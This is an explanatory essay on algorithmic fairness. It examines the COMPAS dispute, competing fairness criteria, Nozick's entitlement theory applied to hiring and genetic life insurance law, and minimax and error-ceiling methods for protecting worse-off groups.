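Real predictions are imperfect, which creates a further conflict. Suppose the office uses a test that satisfies equalized odds, passing 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones in both groups. In group A, the test passes 48 suitable and 8 unsuitable applicants, so 86 per cent of those who pass would complete the course. In group B, it passes 24 suitable and 14 unsuitable applicants, so only 63 per cent of those who pass would complete it. Predictive value is unequal because fewer members of group B are suitable.

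This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts the dispute. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. By another measure the program treated the groups equally, because black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect algorithm cannot satisfy both equalized odds and equal predictive value if the groups reoffend at different rates.

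Heidari and colleagues find this less troubling than it sounds. The two criteria rest on different views of what people are accountable for, and usually at most one of those views is acceptable in a given setting, so there is little reason to want both criteria. This is a good answer for anyone who has already settled what people are accountable for, but the parties to the COMPAS dispute had not settled that.

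Philosophers have not agreed on a criterion. Brian Hedden holds that a fair score must be equally strong evidence about members of every group, which favours a version of equal predictive value. Lily Hu (2025) replies that everyone belongs to many groups. A score may be equally strong evidence about black and white defendants but not, for example, about younger and older ones, and only a perfect algorithm could avoid this for every possible group.

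Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. In the office's imperfect test, group A has 8 false positives and 12 false negatives, while group B has 14 and 6. These ratios differ greatly even though the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups. Deborah Hellman's more cautious view therefore seems better. She holds that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not establish it, because they also depend on how common success is in each group.

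None of these proposals addresses why the groups differ, which is the central question under the equity principle. Hellman argues elsewhere that if black applicants have less wealth because of past discrimination, a lender that relies on accurate data about wealth carries that injustice forward. She regards this as a moral reason against the lender's decision, though other reasons can outweigh it.

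In *AI Fairness* (2025), Derek Leben looks for a more general answer in Rawls, as Miller reports in *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*. According to the bookseller's summary, Angus & Robertson's *AI Fairness* (2025), companies can seldom satisfy every criterion at once, so they will have to choose the one they think is correct. Leben also examines what must be given up for fairness and when that is acceptable.

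### Fair contests and fair life chances

Arif Khan and colleagues classify ideas of equal opportunity by whether they concern a fair contest at a single decision point or fair chances over a lifetime, and by whether they are backward-looking or forward-looking.

| | Looking back | Looking forward |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contests | *Formal*: reward the qualifications people already have | *Formal-plus*: estimate correctly how well people will do |
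| Fair life chances | *Luck egalitarian*: compare people with others in the same circumstances | *Rawls*: give equally talented people equal prospects from now on |

They associate equal predictive value with the formal view and equalized odds with the formal-plus view, a term they take from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. They read the proof about COMPAS as showing that no contest can both reward past performance and estimate future performance fairly when people have had unequal chances in life.

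They illustrate the four views with a college that admits students on a single test score. One group scores much lower than the other because of its circumstances. On the formal view, the college sets one pass mark, which excludes almost everyone in the lower-scoring group. On the formal-plus view, it sets a lower mark for that group, because the test underestimates how well its members would do at college. A luck egalitarian college admits Alice, from the lower-scoring group, and Bob, from the other, if both score at the same high percentile within their own groups. A Rawlsian college also gives Alice tutoring and a scholarship, because she would otherwise have to work harder than Bob to do equally well there.

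In the training case, a lottery among the 90 suitable applicants satisfies both the formal and formal-plus views, because the office's prediction is perfect and there is no error to correct. The luck egalitarian view gives each group 30 of the 60 places. A follower of Rawls would also ask what could be done for the 70 applicants in group B who are not ready, and that question remains however the places are divided.

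Arif Khan and colleagues reject the claim by Heidari and colleagues that equalized odds and equal selection rates express Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Rawls's principle concerns access to education and careers over a whole life, so an algorithm cannot satisfy it by equalising rates at a single decision. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich had earlier listed both criteria, in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), as ways in which computer scientists put Rawls into practice, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. The later view is the better reading of Rawls, but it undermines only Heidari and colleagues' label, since their derivation holds for anyone who accepts the relevant definition of effort.

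In the earlier paper, Arif Khan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstance. For example, a child born into a circus family might have a gift for acrobatics and practise hard. The family responds with more training, and the child works harder still. The child's skill comes from both effort and luck, and no calculation can divide it between them. Khan and colleagues don't think this child's advantage has to be unfair, but they see a problem when the same circumstances help or hinder people in almost every career.

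*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) discusses the danger that algorithms will reinforce "patterned inequality", in which existing disadvantage leads to more of it, and that the same people will lose out in many allocations. This is difficult to detect by checking one algorithm at a time. If every employment office in a country favoured the same applicants, each could meet its chosen fairness criterion while some people never got a place anywhere.

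### Predictions and distribution rules

Kuppler and colleagues think that people in many of these debates confuse predicting who has some attribute with deciding who should get a resource. The training case supports their view. The office's predictions are right about everybody, so they satisfy equal true positive rates, equalized odds, equal predictive value and equal accuracy, but the office still needs a rule for dividing the places.

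Kuppler and colleagues compared the standard fairness criteria for algorithms with the main theories of distributive justice and found only two connections. Criteria such as equalized odds apply equality of opportunity to how prediction errors are distributed, and requiring equal selection rates reflects a form of luck egalitarianism. Other theories, such as those based on need, have no counterpart among these criteria.

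They consider even these two connections weak. People may deserve different amounts of a resource, but nobody deserves a greater risk that an algorithm will misjudge them. Equalized odds allows this risk to differ, because an algorithm may misjudge people who would succeed more often than people who would fail, as long as each error rate is the same in both groups.

Their objection to equal selection rates bears directly on the equity principle. They imagine an office that trains jobseekers who are likely to stay unemployed. Women face a higher risk than men because employers discriminate against them. With equal selection rates, women would get no more help than men, although they need more because of a circumstance they did not choose. Equal selection rates help a disadvantaged group when places go to the people who are most ready, but can work against that group when places go to the people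 most at risk.

They conclude that a prediction should describe the world as it is, including its injustices, so that a separate distribution rule can correct them. This is sensible, but it assumes that the office is predicting the right thing. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. The office may care about completion rates because they make the course look successful. But an applicant who would complete it easily might have found a job without it, while someone less prepared might gain much more from a place.

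### What people think of features nobody chose

Roemer leaves it to each society to decide which factors are circumstances, so public opinion matters to his method. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people to rate how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses in deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. These included things people can partly control, such as their own criminal history, and things they cannot, such as whether their parents had ever been arrested. A majority judged half of the ten unfair.

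The researchers tested eight properties that might explain these judgments. One, taken from luck egalitarianism, was whether a feature results from a person's own choices. Others included whether the feature is relevant, private or reliably measured, and whether it causes crime. In a pilot survey, participants chose reasons for their judgments from a list of the eight properties. They cited relevance in 74 per cent of responses, reliability and causing crime in more than 40 per cent each, and every property in at least 15 per cent. Because the researchers supplied the list, these figures may exaggerate how often people would think of each reason unprompted.

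Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used a person's ratings of the eight properties to predict, with more than 85 per cent accuracy, whether that person would call a feature fair. Six of the properties made a statistically significant difference, including whether the feature was chosen. The exceptions were the two most closely related to discrimination: whether the feature causes unequal outcomes between groups, and whether group membership causes the feature. People seem to care about choice, but also about other properties. Someone might object to using school grades because they have little to do with bail, even if the grades reflect effort.

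Respondents often disagreed about whether a feature was fair, mostly because they disagreed about its properties, especially its causes and effects. When they assessed a feature the same way, they tended to reach the same moral judgment. This is encouraging for Roemer's approach, since evidence can sometimes settle whether growing up in a dangerous neighbourhood leads to crime.

A more recent study suggests that such disagreements can persist. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated similar candidates or defendants alike whatever their group. Others read about one that, among similar people, favoured either historically marginalised groups or privileged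 groups.

Participants of all political views and backgrounds approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the dominant racial group were divided in the same way.

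Lima and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust did not change their views of such algorithms. An employment office that chose 30 people from each group would be favouring group B among equally suitable applicants, so it could expect similar disagreement. To persuade the sceptics, it would probably need specific evidence that worse circumstances had left group B less prepared, and even that might not be enough.

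## What entitlement to one's talents implies for algorithmic decisions

When the employment office gives 30 of its 60 training places to each group, half of the 60 suitable applicants from group A miss out, while every suitable applicant from group B gets in. A rejected applicant from group A might appeal to Nozick and insist that he is entitled to benefit from his abilities. He could mean any of three claims:

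- The *earnings claim*: people may keep what others freely pay them for using their talents.
- The *selection claim*: the best-qualified applicants have a right to the job, loan or place.
- The *discretion claim*: whoever owns a job, loan or place may offer it to anyone, by any rule.

The rejected applicant needs the selection claim, but Nozick's theory supports only the other two claims. The selection claim even conflicts with one of them, the discretion claim, because an owner who must choose the best applicant is not free to choose by any other rule.

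### No right to be chosen

Argument G, which derives people's entitlement to their holdings from their entitlement to their talents, supports the earnings claim. But people earn nothing from a talent until somebody agrees to pay for it. Wilt Chamberlain's spectators would have owed him nothing if they had stayed at home, however well he played.

Nozick comes closest to discussing selection when he imagines an owner who will deal with anyone who meets some condition, such as being able to do a certain job. He asks whether it is unfair that the candidate with better opportunities to meet the condition gets the job. He grants that equalising the candidates' opportunities would violate no entitlement of the owner or of the better-placed candidate, who is entitled to what he has but "has no entitlement that it be more than another has". He objects instead to seizing other people's holdings to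 pay for the change.

A rule that the best-qualified applicant must get the job would also be a patterned principle in Nozick's sense. One of his examples is "Distribute according to I.Q." He also denies that anyone should insist on the pattern Hayek saw in markets, in which income follows the value of people's services. A law that made employers hire whoever an algorithm ranked highest would therefore face the same objection as a law that required equal selection rates.

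Nozick defends the discretion claim in a reply to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who had argued that the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health. Nozick asks whether barbers must then cut the hair of whoever most needs a haircut. He sees nothing unjust in a barber choosing the customers he most likes talking to, or serving only those who tip well. By the same reasoning, a company could justly use a hiring algorithm that selects for good workers or for pleasant lunch companions.

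Nozick thinks we would find it disturbing if people always used a random device to decide whom to give their holdings to, and he is more comfortable defending a system in which most transfers have a point. This might worry an employer whose algorithm rejects people for reasons nobody can explain, but Nozick does not require a transfer to have a good reason in order to be valid.

Some computer scientists have turned the selection claim into a fairness criterion. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes an employer whose algorithm favours men. After the employer adjusts it, a man complains that he was not offered an interview when women with very similar qualifications were. One version of individual fairness would support his complaint if he were better qualified, because it forbids an algorithm to favour less qualified people over more qualified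 ones. A supporter could defend this criterion by appealing to desert or efficiency, but Nozick's theory does not support it.

An agreement can still give an applicant a right to be selected. Suppose a company charges an entry fee and promises places to the 60 highest scorers. An applicant who pays and scores in the top 60 has a claim against the company, which would commit fraud if it took the fees while secretly using another rule. The right comes from the promise, so it would be just as strong if the company had promised places to the 60 tallest applicants.

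Managers who choose on a company's behalf may also owe its shareholders a duty to choose well, since they are handling the shareholders' property. If a bank's algorithm carelessly rejects a reliable borrower, the shareholders lose a profitable loan, but on Nozick's theory the borrower loses nothing he was entitled to.

### A company with sixty places

Suppose a company runs the training course with money it acquired justly. It could hold a lottery among the 90 suitable applicants, which would admit about 40 from group A and 20 from group B. It could instead admit 30 from each group, or fill all 60 places from group A because the owner dislikes group B. On Nozick's theory, no rejected applicant could complain of injustice in any of these cases.

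On Nozick's view, a law would wrong a private company if it imposed equal selection rates, imposed the lottery, or stopped the company from voluntarily favouring group B. His objection therefore does not support people who, in the name of merit, want the state to forbid voluntary affirmative action.

CCC describes the *four-fifths rule*, an American guideline that comes close to requiring parity. If a protected group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, regulators treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The rule can apply to training as well as hiring. The lottery would fail it, because it selects 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, a ratio of one half. To pass, the company would have to admit at least 27 people from group B and at most 33 from group A. Everyone admitted would still complete the course, so the company would lose only control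 over the choice, but Nozick would think that loss enough to condemn the rule.

Some defenders of the discretion claim expect competition to limit prejudice. CCC distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In *taste-based discrimination*, the decision-maker dislikes dealing with a group. In *statistical discrimination*, the decision-maker has no such dislike but uses group membership to predict how well a person will do. Crediting the economist Gary Becker, CCC notes that competition weakens taste-based discrimination when decision-makers differ in their tastes. Firms without the prejudice can profit by hiring the good workers whom others turn away.

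In the training case, though, a prejudiced owner loses nothing by discriminating. Group A alone has 60 suitable applicants, so the company can exclude group B completely and still fill every place with someone who will finish.

Competition can even reward statistical discrimination. With the imperfect test described earlier, people who pass are more likely to complete the course if they are from group A than if they are from group B. A company that wanted as many people as possible to finish would take all 56 who pass from group A and only 4 from group B. About 51 of the 60 would finish, compared with 46 if the company drew names at random from everyone who passed. An algorithm trained to predict completion could make the same choice without anyone at the company disliking group B.

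On Nozick's view, private bodies may impose fairness criteria that the state may not. CCC points out that some online platforms, such as Lyft, choose matches for people, while others, such as Airbnb, help people search. A rental platform could require its hosts to accept guests without seeing their photographs. Hosts who object can advertise elsewhere, so the rule takes nothing they are entitled to.

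### Courts, benefit offices and public schools

A government cannot rely on the discretion claim. Nozick accepts that governments must justify treating people differently, since they have no right to act on a whim. His objection to parity is therefore weak when a court uses an algorithm to decide on bail or a public body uses one to allocate benefits or school places.

Nozick would object to the benefits and the schools themselves, since he thinks the state should do little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. But his objection is to the taxes that pay for them, so it applies equally to a public school that selects by examination and one that admits equal shares of each group. Even Nozick's minimal state includes courts, so the duty to justify differences applies to them in full.

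The duty does not determine which criterion a public body should use. Binns connects individual fairness with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, which says judges should decide the same way when the facts are the same. The man who missed an interview therefore has a stronger complaint against a government department than against a private firm. The department would owe him an explanation, perhaps that women tend to do the job better than their applications suggest. If it had kept the original algorithm, it would have owed the women an explanation instead.

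Bail also differs from hiring because a job applicant wants something that belongs to somebody else, whereas a defendant wants to keep his own liberty. A court that detains a man who would have committed no crime takes away something he had a right to. Nozick's theory therefore gives courts a strong reason to detain fewer people by mistake in every group, but no reason to equalise the error rates by wrongly detaining more people from the group that now has the lower rate.

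Nozick leaves a little room for equality in a footnote, where he suggests that it might help to choose between distributions when the principle of rectification permits more than one. He adds that it might also help to settle otherwise arbitrary features of a statute, where "a line must be drawn". The cut-off on a risk score is often such a line. If nothing else favours detaining defendants at a score of 7 rather than 8, a court could reasonably pick the cut-off that makes the error rates more equal.

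Rectification can justify more than this if past injustice caused the gap between the groups. Suppose the state once shut group B's families out of good schools, and this is why only 30 of its members are ready for the course rather than 45. Without the injustice, a lottery would have given group B about 26 places instead of 20.

But reserving 26 places would mostly help the wrong people, because the places would go to members of group B who are ready anyway, and the 15 whom the injustice left unprepared would get none. A preparatory course or a payment for those 15 would be closer to what Nozick's principle requires. If officials cannot identify them, reserved places might serve as a rough substitute.

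Past injustice can also weaken a private owner's entitlement. A company that built its wealth on stolen land or forced labour is not fully entitled to the money that pays for its training places, so it can't claim the right to allocate them by any rule it likes.

### Low genetic risk and low premiums

Life insurance is a good test of the three claims, because private companies set prices by predicting how long people will live, and the predictions can depend on genes. A premium is *actuarially fair* if it equals the expected cost of the insured person's claims:

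premium = probability of a claim × sum insured

Suppose that Lena and Hugo each want $100,000 of life insurance for a year. Lena's genes give her a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in that time, and Hugo's give him a 0.5 per cent chance. Her actuarially fair premium, which excludes the expenses and profit that real insurers add, is $100, and his is $500. An insurer with equal numbers of customers like each of them could also break even by charging everyone $300.

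| Pricing | Lena pays | Hugo pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers use genetic results | $100 | $500 |
| Insurers ignore genetic results, and everyone buys | $300 | $300 |
| Half of the people like Lena volunteer their results | $100 if she volunteers, $367 if not | $367 |
| Everyone like Lena volunteers | $100 | $500 |

If an insurer offers Lena cover for $100, the earnings claim supports her in accepting it, and a law against the offer interferes with a voluntary exchange. But she has no right to be offered that price. If every insurer preferred to charge $300, perhaps because its owners disliked genetic pricing, she could not complain of injustice on Nozick's theory. Hugo could not complain about paying $500 either. So the theory protects insurers who want to charge actuarially fair premiums but gives low-risk customers no right to them.

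Under the equity principle, genes are a circumstance, so Lena and Hugo should pay the same. If Hugo's higher risk came from smoking, and smoking counted as a choice, it would be fair to charge him more.

Insurers defend pricing by risk on grounds of fairness as well as solvency. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a review of Britain's voluntary agreement with the industry, says that insurers need proportionate access to health information to price premiums accurately and offer consumers "fairly priced insurance". In a 1990 article on insurers and HIV, the philosopher Norman Daniels argued that a premium can be actuarially fair without being morally fair. To infer moral fairness from actuarial fairness, he thought, insurers must assume that people are entitled to profit from any of their traits, including a low risk of disease. This assumption is close to the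 view CCC attributes to Nozick. The political scientist Deborah Stone (1993) contrasted actuarial fairness with solidarity, under which healthy people help to pay for the sick.

Actuarial fairness also depends on what the insurer knows. Without genetic data, Lena and Hugo each appear to have a 0.3 per cent chance of dying, and the actuarially fair premium for both is $300. With that data Lena's premium drops to $100, and with still better data it would change again. An insurer that could foresee every death would charge $100,000 to those about to die and nothing to anyone else, and nobody would have any use for insurance. Actuarial fairness alone therefore can't establish that $100 is the right price for Lena. She also has to show why insurers should use this particular information.

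The argument from solvency is stronger. The UK review uses the term *anti-selection* for the problem that customers know more about their risks than insurers do. If Lena has seen her test result and will pay no more than $250, she and others like her will not buy at $300. Only people like Hugo will remain, and the premium will rise to $500. The ban will then have left Lena without cover and Hugo no better off.

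So far there is little sign of this in Britain. Under the code, insurers may ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, a severe inherited brain disorder, and only for life cover above £500,000. The UK government reports that insurers have not applied to add another condition in more than 20 years. In 2023, 93 per cent of life policies were below the limit, according to the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance annual report 2024 government summary*. But few people have known much about their genetic risks until now. Ministers plan to offer a genomic health service to everyone in England by the end of the decade, which could make anti-selection more serious.

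Australia has gone further by banning life insurers from using genetic test results. The ban took effect on 8 October 2026 and replaced an industry moratorium that let insurers ask for results when cover exceeded certain limits, such as A$500,000 for death cover. *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as A$1.65 million. Insurers may not request results, encourage people to provide them, or ask for complete medical records that might contain them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026).

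The government's main reason was to stop people from avoiding useful tests. The fear had some basis. Insurance News reports that a submission to a parliamentary committee cited 2021 research in which about 10 per cent of people who disclosed results were refused cover or offered worse terms.

The Australian ban has an exception that matters for Lena. Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) confirms that people may volunteer their results, and that insurers may use them if this doesn't make the offer worse. Regulation Tomorrow adds that the insurer needs written consent and must not have solicited the information. When the government published its 2025 draft, Financial Newswire's *Legislation creates exception on life insurer genetic testing* reported that volunteers might get discounts. In Britain, the NHS Genomics Education Programme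 reports that many respondents to the government's 2023 call for evidence on its code also thought sharing negative results might lower premiums.

The exception lets people gain from good genes and shields others from the direct use of bad ones, but everyone else has to pay for the discounts. If half of the people like Lena volunteer their test results and pay $100, the average cost of insuring everyone else rises from $300 to $367. If all of them volunteer, Hugo pays $500, although no insurer has looked at his genes. The conditions listed in Regulation Tomorrow cover the use of a person's own genetic information, so they don't seem to prevent this. The effect will be small as long as few people have had tests and insurers offer few discounts.

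*Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom* points out that family history also reveals something about genes and that the British code allows insurers to use it. The Australian definition of protected information does not cover the names of diseases diagnosed in a person's relatives. A man whose father had Huntington's disease may therefore pay more in either country without taking a test. If he has tested negative, volunteering the result could lower his premium.

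Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 made it a crime to require a genetic test, or the disclosure of a result, as a condition of a contract. The Act covers far more than insurance, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2020. Companies may use results if the person agrees in writing, so Canadian law also allows people like Lena to volunteer theirs.

The United States has the narrowest protection of the four. The only insurance covered by the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is health insurance, so life insurers may use genetic results unless a state forbids it, as Florida did in 2020.

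### Duties that bind private owners

Laws like these limit what private companies may do with their own property, so anyone who accepts the discretion claim without qualification must reject them. Most people accept at least some such laws, and philosophers and lawyers have defended them in several ways.

One defence is that owning a business never included the right to turn people away for any reason. English common law required innkeepers and carriers to serve travellers who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse. The legal scholar Joseph Singer argued in 1996 that this duty had once extended to businesses open to the public more generally. A follower of Nozick can answer that old laws may have been unjust. In *Forbidden Grounds* (1992), the libertarian legal scholar Richard Epstein accepted a duty to serve everyone where a firm has a monopoly, but he wanted to repeal the laws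 against discrimination by employers who compete for workers.

Epstein's position is reasonable if people can easily find another employer after one rejects them. It is much less convincing if all employers reject the same people, which can happen because they share a prejudice or because they have all bought the same screening software. Many small firms could then shut a group out as thoroughly as a monopoly would.

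The philosopher Sophia Moreau offered a more direct challenge in "What Is Discrimination?" (2010), arguing that people have a right to make choices about their lives without having to treat traits such as race or sex as disadvantages. An employer who refuses black applicants violates that right, much as a thief violates a right to property. The argument has the same form as Nozick's view that owners may not use their property to violate other people's rights. Nozick would deny that this particular right exists, because respecting it requires the use of jobs and buildings that belong to others. But he offers no precise theory of where rights come from, so he has weak grounds for ruling it out.

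A duty of this kind would still leave owners with much discretion. An employer who may not consider race can choose by test scores, by lottery or by handwriting, whereas a law requiring equal selection rates or the most accurate prediction would constrain every choice the employer made. Anyone who gives some weight to owners' claim to discretion therefore has a reason to prefer a ban on using particular traits to a law of that sort. But the ban may achieve less than its supporters hope. When employers could no longer ask about criminal records, they used race to guess who had one.

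## What a guaranteed minimum implies for algorithmic decisions

Even if employers may not use particular traits to reject people, someone whom every employer rejects for permitted reasons may still have nothing to live on. CCC's second objection is that equity requires a minimum for that person too. The main fairness criteria for algorithms compare rates between groups and set no minimum for any individual.

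### Destitute applicants

In the training case, the office has 60 places, and 90 of its 200 applicants would complete the course. Suppose that each place comes with a living allowance, that 20 of the applicants will be destitute without help, and that 10 of those 20 would not complete the course. Every rule that selects only applicants likely to complete the course leaves those 10 out, however it divides the places between groups A and B. A lottery among the 90 who would complete it would turn away a third of them, including on average about 3 of the other 10 destitute applicants, so about 13 of the 20 would remain destitute.

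The office could even satisfy equal selection rates by closing the course. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that this criterion permits any selection rate from 0 to 100 per cent, provided it is the same in each group.

Under a need-based rule, as Kuppler and colleagues formulate it, a person should get the resource if and only if they would otherwise have less than a set threshold. To apply this rule, the office has to know what each applicant has to live on, but not completion rates. If it can check applicants' resources directly, it doesn't need to predict anything.

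The office could reserve 20 places for destitute people and give the other 40 to people likely to finish the course. Fifty people would then finish instead of 60, and 10 would attend mainly for the allowance. It would make more sense to pay the 20 destitute people an allowance whether or not they take the course.

An office sometimes has to predict need, for example to help people before their savings run out. Suppose that 4 of the 20 people in need are in group A and 16 are in group B, and that a model misses 1 in group A and 4 in group B. The true positive rate is 75% in both groups, but 5 people get no help. Someone who wants a guaranteed minimum will try to reduce that number, even if that means making many unnecessary payments. The surest way to miss nobody is to pay everyone, as Van Parijs's basic income would.

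### Parity, minimax and a ceiling on errors

Suppose that an agency can choose among three models for predicting who needs help, and that groups A and B have 1,000 people each.

| | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Average | People misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 300 |
| Model 2 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 380 |
| Model 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 500 |

If the agency insists on equal error rates, it can use Model 2 or Model 3 but not Model 1. Equality alone gives it no reason to prefer Model 2, even though Model 3 is worse for both groups.

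*Minimax* means making the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. Under this rule the agency chooses Model 2, because its highest group error rate is 19 per cent, compared with 20 and 25 per cent for the alternatives. The rule resembles Rawls's difference principle, with accuracy in place of income.

The counterpart of a guaranteed minimum is a ceiling on each group's error rate. If the ceiling is 22 per cent and the agency wants the best average among the models that meet it, the agency chooses Model 1. This rule corresponds to restricted utility, which favours the highest average that still guarantees a minimum.

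Choosing Model 2 over Model 1 prevents 10 errors in group B and causes 90 more in group A. This choice is worthwhile only if an error in group B matters more than nine times as much as one in group A. An error in group B might matter that much if the group is much poorer and a mistake leaves its members hungry, but the error rates do not measure this.

The agency still has to justify a ceiling of 22 per cent. If it chose 18 per cent, none of the models would qualify, and it would have to gather better data or stop relying on predictions. The ability to reject every model is one advantage of a ceiling over minimax, which always selects the best available model even if all of them are terrible.

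Neither rule protects each individual. Under Model 1, 200 members of group B are misjudged, and the ceiling allows up to 220. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, describes group minimax as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Rigobon prefers to start from each person's loss, and proposes a measure that lies between the average loss and the largest one:

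L = (1/λ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λℓᵢ)]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of person i, n is the number of people, and λ sets how much the worst losses count. L is close to the average loss when λ is close to 0 and approaches the largest loss as λ grows. A version for groups uses each group's average loss instead of individual losses. With λ = 10, Model 1 scores 0.162 and Model 2 scores 0.190, so Model 1 is better. With λ = 100, Model 1 scores 0.193 and Model 2 is better. The designer therefore has to choose λ, much as a supporter of a floor has to choose its level.

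### Training a model for the worst-off group

An agency seldom has a set of finished models to choose from, so it needs a way to train one. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, treat training as a game between a *learner*, which builds models, and a *regulator*, which sets how much each group's errors count:

1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
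2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηe), where e is the group's error rate under that model and η is a step size. Groups with more errors gain weight relative to the others.
4. They repeat the second and third steps many times. The final model is a random choice among the models from all the rounds.

If the learner could use only the three models above, it would begin with Model 1. With η fixed at 1, group B's weight relative to group A's would grow by about 10.5 per cent a round. After 22 rounds it would be more than nine times as large, and the learner would switch to Model 2. The relative weights would then stop changing, because both groups have the same error rate under Model 2. After many rounds, the final mixture would be nearly all Model 2.

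Diana and colleagues prove that with K groups the method comes within δ of the lowest possible maximum error after ln K / (2δ²) rounds. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner can always find the best model for the current weights. It can for linear regression, but for most yes-or-no predictions it has to approximate.

A second version of the method sets a ceiling on each group's error rate. The regulator adds weight to a group while its error rate is above the ceiling and removes the extra weight when the rate is below it. The learner then tries to minimize overall error while keeping every group under the ceiling.

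Diana and colleagues compared minimax with equal error rates on the COMPAS reoffending data, with groups defined by race and sex. Under minimax, the worst group had an error rate of about 32.5 per cent, and some groups had rates as low as 29.5 per cent. Forcing the rates to be equal raised every group's rate to 38 to 39 per cent. Requiring equality here was like choosing Model 3 when Model 2 was available. The figures come from the training data, so they show what the methods can optimise, not how well they would predict new cases.

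In the same data, a stricter guarantee meant a higher overall error. When the researchers minimised overall error, the highest false positive rate of any group was about 37 per cent. Limiting that rate to 5 per cent gave an overall error of 39 per cent, and reducing it to zero gave 44 per cent. A model can always achieve zero by predicting that nobody will reoffend, just as a benefit office can avoid all wrongful refusals by refusing nobody.

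These methods need to know who belongs to which group, at least during training. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) deals with services that lack this information. One example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Frustrated users leave, the company has less data on those accents, and the next version works even worse for the minority-accent users who stay.

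The researchers' training method ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold. For the other examples, it squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 count as 0, 0.01 and 0.36. The model therefore improves mainly by reducing its worst mistakes. If a minority makes up at least a known share of users, the researchers can calculate an upper limit on that group's average loss without identifying its members.

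The researchers tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. A thousand online workers copied tweets in either African-American or standard American English and answered a survey, which the researchers used to simulate how the user base would change. For the African-American tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would continue rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for the standard tweets.

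Hashimoto and colleagues present this as an application of Rawls, with accuracy as the resource to distribute. But they call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the largest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. These people may also be outliers or may be feeding the system false data.

*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for algorithmic fairness, describes cases in which minimax training gives results indistinguishable from those of ordinary training. This can happen when a model fits its training data perfectly, because no group then has any errors left to reduce.

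### Levelling down

Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 would be *levelling down*, which means making some people worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many methods for enforcing equality between groups partly level down. Their example is an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white ones.

Suppose that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system identifies 90 of the white patients and 70 of the black patients. The designers can reclassify some doubtful cases among black patients as high risk. This raises the number identified from 70 to 80, but some healthy people get unnecessary scans. If the designers think more false alarms would do too much harm, they can still equalise the true positive rates by reclassifying 10 of the 90 white patients as low risk. But then 10 more people have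 an undetected cancer, and no black patient is better off.

Software that equalises true positive rates can lower one group's rate even if no designer intends it to. The rates can be equal at a high or a low level, so the software needs another criterion for choosing the level, and it usually maximises accuracy. Changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so the software tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until the two are equal.

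Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each example, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. Developers could easily overlook the fall, because standard reports show only the gap between groups.

An alternative to requiring equal rates is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires every group's rate to reach a certain level. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help meet this requirement. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, raising the minimum selection rate first increased women's rate until it matched men's, and then increased both. For the same degree of equality, the method usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does. In cancer screening, it also requires money for the extra scans.

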